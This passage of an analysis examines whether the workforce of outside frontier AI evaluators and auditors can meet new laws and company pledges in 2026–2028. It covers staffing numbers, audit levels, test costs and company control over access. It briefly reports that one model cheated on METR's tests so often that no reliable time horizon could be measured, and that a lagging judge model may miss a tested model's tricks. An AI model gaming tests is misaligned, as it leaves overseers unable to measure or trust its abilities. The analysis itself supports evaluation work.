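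A judge from a rival company would be more independent, but using one could require sending transcripts from an unreleased model to a competitor. An evaluation body can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. But in July 2026, UK AISI reported that recent open-weight models had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A judge that is several months behind the model it is judging may fail to detect that model's tricks.

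Automation could also make evaluators more dependent on the companies they test. If METR replaced staff with AI agents, it would need even more free use of AI companies' models. A company that stopped offering free use could then disrupt METR's testing of every company's models.

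## Is the demand for testing growing faster than the workforce?

Laws and promises taking effect between mid-2026 and early 2028 will bring much more outside checking of frontier AI companies, but few require anyone to test a model. Some call for a frontier AI audit, which is an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices. An auditor may spend more time reading records than running tests.

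| Source of work | Date | What it involves | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | June 2026 | about a month of government access to advanced models before release | no |
| EU AI Act | since 2 August 2026 | the AI Office may evaluate models itself | yes |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | pledged in September 2026 | outsiders working inside the company | no |
| White House accord | auditors due by 31 December 2026 | an outside auditor or evaluator who checks safety controls | no |
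| New York's RAISE Act | from 1 January 2027 | safety duties, but no independent audit | yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | from 1 January 2028 | a yearly independent audit | yes |

### What the laws require

Illinois has the strictest audit rule. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with the state's new law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later.

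An auditor can do much of this without testing a model. According to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315* (2026), the law requires companies to publish a safety framework that covers third-party evaluations, among other subjects. If a company commits in its framework to a cyber test before every release, the auditor can look for records of the test, but an evaluator is needed to judge whether the test was any good.

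Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies qualify and each audit takes ten weeks for a team of four, one of whom is an evaluator. The audits would take 200 person-weeks in total, but evaluators would work only 50 of them, or just over one person-year. The law may also create more testing indirectly. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, a company must publish how far third-party evaluators were involved, and some companies won't want to report that they used none.

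As of July 2026, neither California nor New York required independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Two California bills dealt with the supply of auditors instead. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

The EU can evaluate models but has no quota to meet, so the work this creates depends on how many tests the AI Office decides to run. New national institutes, such as Australia's, compete for the same specialists, though they can also share results.

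The American order of June 2026 matters mainly for its timing. It asks for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The shorter period doesn't reduce the work, so more people have to do it at once. One person could do twelve person-weeks of testing within 90 days, but finishing it in a month takes three people. If two companies release models in the same month, testing both takes six people, some of whom may have little to test the month after.

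### What the companies have promised

Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator who would check that its safety controls work. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

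On 3 December the White House added dates to the accord. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That gives six companies four weeks to find an auditor. Because there are so few evaluators, some will probably hire a consultancy or extend an existing arrangement.

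Meeting the pledges on embedded evaluators could take up far more of evaluators' time. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. METR's six embedded staff have the most access and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the least. It is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. An evaluator at the middle level would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval, though Anthropic could still demand redactions.

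Anthropic has also chosen the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but is discussing pilots in which non-profits use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, so donors have to fund the METR staff who help Anthropic keep its promise.

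Large consultancies have the staff to meet this demand quickly, but many also sell other services to AI companies or partner with them. Accenture and Anthropic, for example, have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. This rule is sensible, but it would leave AI companies with fewer firms to choose from.

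"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents, and noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Krell may have an interest in bigger teams because he works in AI security, but his concern is reasonable. If all six signatories of the accord took in six embedded evaluators each, they would need 36 people, more than METR's 25 technical staff.

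### Why each test takes more work

METR's time-horizon tasks are becoming too easy for the best models. In its August 2026 job advert, METR said the suite was close to saturation, meaning that models can do nearly all of it, and that it expected to be running a replacement within 6 to 18 months. The new suite will need longer tasks, which require longer human baselines.

In January 2026, METR was already behind on its long tasks, having measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. Three successful human attempts at each of the other 26 would take at least 624 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost about $62,000, which METR could easily afford.

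The cost rises quickly with the length of the tasks. METR has already simulated working with models that can do 200-hour tasks. The table below shows what it would take to get three successful human attempts at each of 30 tasks, again at $100 an hour. It assumes that half of all attempts fail and that failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

| Length of each task | Hours of skilled work | Cost |
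|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1,440 | $144,000 |
| 40 hours | 7,200 | $720,000 |
| 200 hours | 36,000 | $3.6 million |

The bottom row is about 20 person-years of work, 14 times the hours in all the baselines that Kwa and colleagues used. Recruiting people may be harder than paying them, because an engineer who can finish a five-week project alone usually has a job already and would have to take leave to be timed on a test.

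METR pays for baselines when it builds a suite and can reuse them for each new model. But faster progress shortens the time a suite stays useful. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). At that pace, a suite that would once have lasted two years lasts about one, and the yearly cost of baselines nearly doubles. METR can estimate human times instead of measuring them, but this makes the results less reliable.

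Evaluators also test for more things than they used to. METR has begun to measure not only what models can do, but also what they tend to do and how well people can monitor them. Its first company-wide risk assessment used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, records of past incidents, and private information from four companies. Evaluators now have to reconcile all of this evidence, when before they had to explain a single score.

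### A rough estimate of the work

The number of person-years needed to test frontier models can be written as

person-years = developers × releases a year × test areas × person-weeks per area ÷ working weeks in a year

The number of person-weeks per area is the hardest figure to find. METR's short placements inside companies suggest it is low. METR reported three-week exercises with one person at Anthropic and two people at OpenAI, or three and six person-weeks, each for one area.

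The company-wide risk assessment suggests a higher figure. It took METR about three months and covered three areas (capabilities, alignment and monitoring) at four companies. The size of the team has to be guessed from METR's budget. METR wanted about $5 million for risk assessment in 2026, which would pay for 11 people at the Institute for Progress's figure of $454,000 each. Over 13 weeks, they would put in 143 person-weeks, or about 12 for each area at each company.

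The estimates below are illustrative. They assume that evaluators work 44 weeks a year and spend half their time on live tests and the rest on writing tasks, building tools and research.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Releases a year from each | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Test areas | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Person-weeks per area | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| **Person-years of testing** | **2** | **20** | **131** |
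| **Evaluators needed** | **4** | **39** | **262** |

METR could handle the low case alone. The middle case needs more people than METR has, but fewer than half of UK AISI's technical staff. The high case needs about twice as many people as the two organizations have combined. This range is too wide to show whether there is a shortage today.

Demand could exceed even the high case. METR's study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic covered one question at one company and took 11 weeks, which would be 33 person-weeks if three people worked on it full-time. Releases may also be the wrong thing to count, because some risk comes from models that companies use only internally. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is about nine a year.

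Duplicated testing affects the demand for evaluators as much as any of these numbers. If the British, American and EU testing bodies each ran the full set of tests on every model, the middle case would require 118 evaluators instead of 39. They could avoid most of that increase by dividing up the tests.

The terms in the same formula multiply, so demand can outgrow the workforce even when individual terms grow slowly. If the number of releases and the work per area each rose by 10% a year, demand would rise by 21%. UK AISI's technical team has recently grown by about 12% a year, and METR's staff by about 17%. Demand is probably growing faster than the workforce, unless automation cuts the work per area by more than harder tests add to it.

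### Can auditing grow without getting worse?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026), written by more than 40 researchers, calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors and warns that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise if quality slips. Some of the researchers work for METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, which could gain work from the proposal.

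Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they can justify. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors spend a limited time on a particular system and rely heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, auditors get more private information and examine the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

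A regulator could use this scale to ration scarce auditors. It could order a level 1 audit of every developer and save the most experienced auditors for the two or three companies with the most capable models. It would have to avoid presenting the level 1 audits as equally reassuring.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that organisations without enough expertise form consortia or hire subcontractors. For example, an accounting firm could manage an audit and check the company's records, while METR tested for loss of control and SecureBio covered biology. The specialists would then spend less time on administration. But if six consortia all planned to use the same METR team, they would have much less capacity than they advertised.

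Some of the safeguards would make auditors scarcer at first. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. Under such a rule, Joe Benton and Josh Engels, who left Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR in 2026, might have had to wait before auditing anyone. The rule is still worth having for audits of a former employer, but a blanket ban on audit work would be hard to justify while so few people can do it.

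The proposal by Brundage and colleagues also adds to the work. An audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, so they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep reviews with continuous automated monitoring and extra checks after major releases or incidents. They want auditors to automate procedures where possible, which would help, but they accept that some costs will always remain.

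### What scarce capacity has cost so far

METR said in its August 2026 advert that its evaluations don't yet have the scale, reliability and speed to play a formal part in regulation. This is a serious limitation now that governments are writing outside evaluators into law. METR staff have also said in the past that they couldn't promise every leading company a thorough evaluation at short notice.

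METR's published work has also changed. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on new models in 2025 but two in 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Over the same 11 months of 2026, METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two studies of companies' internal monitoring and its first assessment of the whole industry.

The drop from nine to two was partly a choice, because METR considers regular assessments of a company more promising for misalignment risks than tests of one model at release. The drop also exaggerates the change, since METR has measured some models without writing a full report on them. Still, a team twice the size might have been able to do both the company assessments and the model tests.

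The autumn of 2026 shows how much work can fall on the same few people. METR's study of research at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. During those weeks METR also published its evaluation of Opus 5.5, testified to the US Senate, reported on OpenAI's monitoring, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and placed six people inside Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide, it was also investigating Anthropic's hacking incidents. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes the research study as separate from the pledge on embedded evaluators, so the pledge seems to have added to METR's workload.

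In Europe, non-profits have taken on some of the work. Founders Pledge, which raises money for charities, argued before the August deadline that the EU AI Office lacked the capacity to enforce the AI Act's safety standards. It recommended giving FAR.AI $500,000 for a consortium working with the office. FAR.AI is a research non-profit that is developing tests of whether models manipulate people. Founders Pledge was appealing for donations, so it had a reason to stress the gap, but if it was right, enforcement in Europe depends partly on donations.

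In these examples, evaluators narrowed or reordered their work, or passed it to someone else. There is much less evidence of tests that nobody ran. If evaluation bodies published how many requests they turned down and why, outsiders could tell how often the reason was a lack of staff.

### Is access a bigger problem than staffing?

METR staff have argued informally that companies' reluctance to share models and information limited testing more than METR's own capacity did. They made this argument before the 2026 pledges, but some recent evidence supports it.

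Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and a larger METR team would not have changed that. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks METR was studying. This is a real dilemma, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in the redactions and also decided what to remove.

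Redactions on this scale are avoidable. None of the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) withheld anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

Weak mandates are also a problem. A company can satisfy the White House accord with an auditor it chooses and a narrow set of questions. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. Training another hundred evaluators would do little to fix this, because the companies could still decide which of them get access.

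Good access doesn't guarantee a useful result. For the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version of it, and the model's raw reasoning. METR still couldn't produce a reliable time horizon because the model cheated so often. METR needed a better test, which takes skilled people months to build.

Whether access or staffing limits testing more depends on the company and the law. For most signatories of the accord, the vague terms and the companies' control over access are probably the bigger limits for now. At Anthropic, METR's staff can see most of what the company's own risk teams see, and six people will probably run out of time before they get through it all. In the EU, companies have had to give the AI Office access on request since August 2026. If the office still runs few tests of its own a year from now, the reason is more likely to be a shortage of evaluators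 than a lack of legal power.
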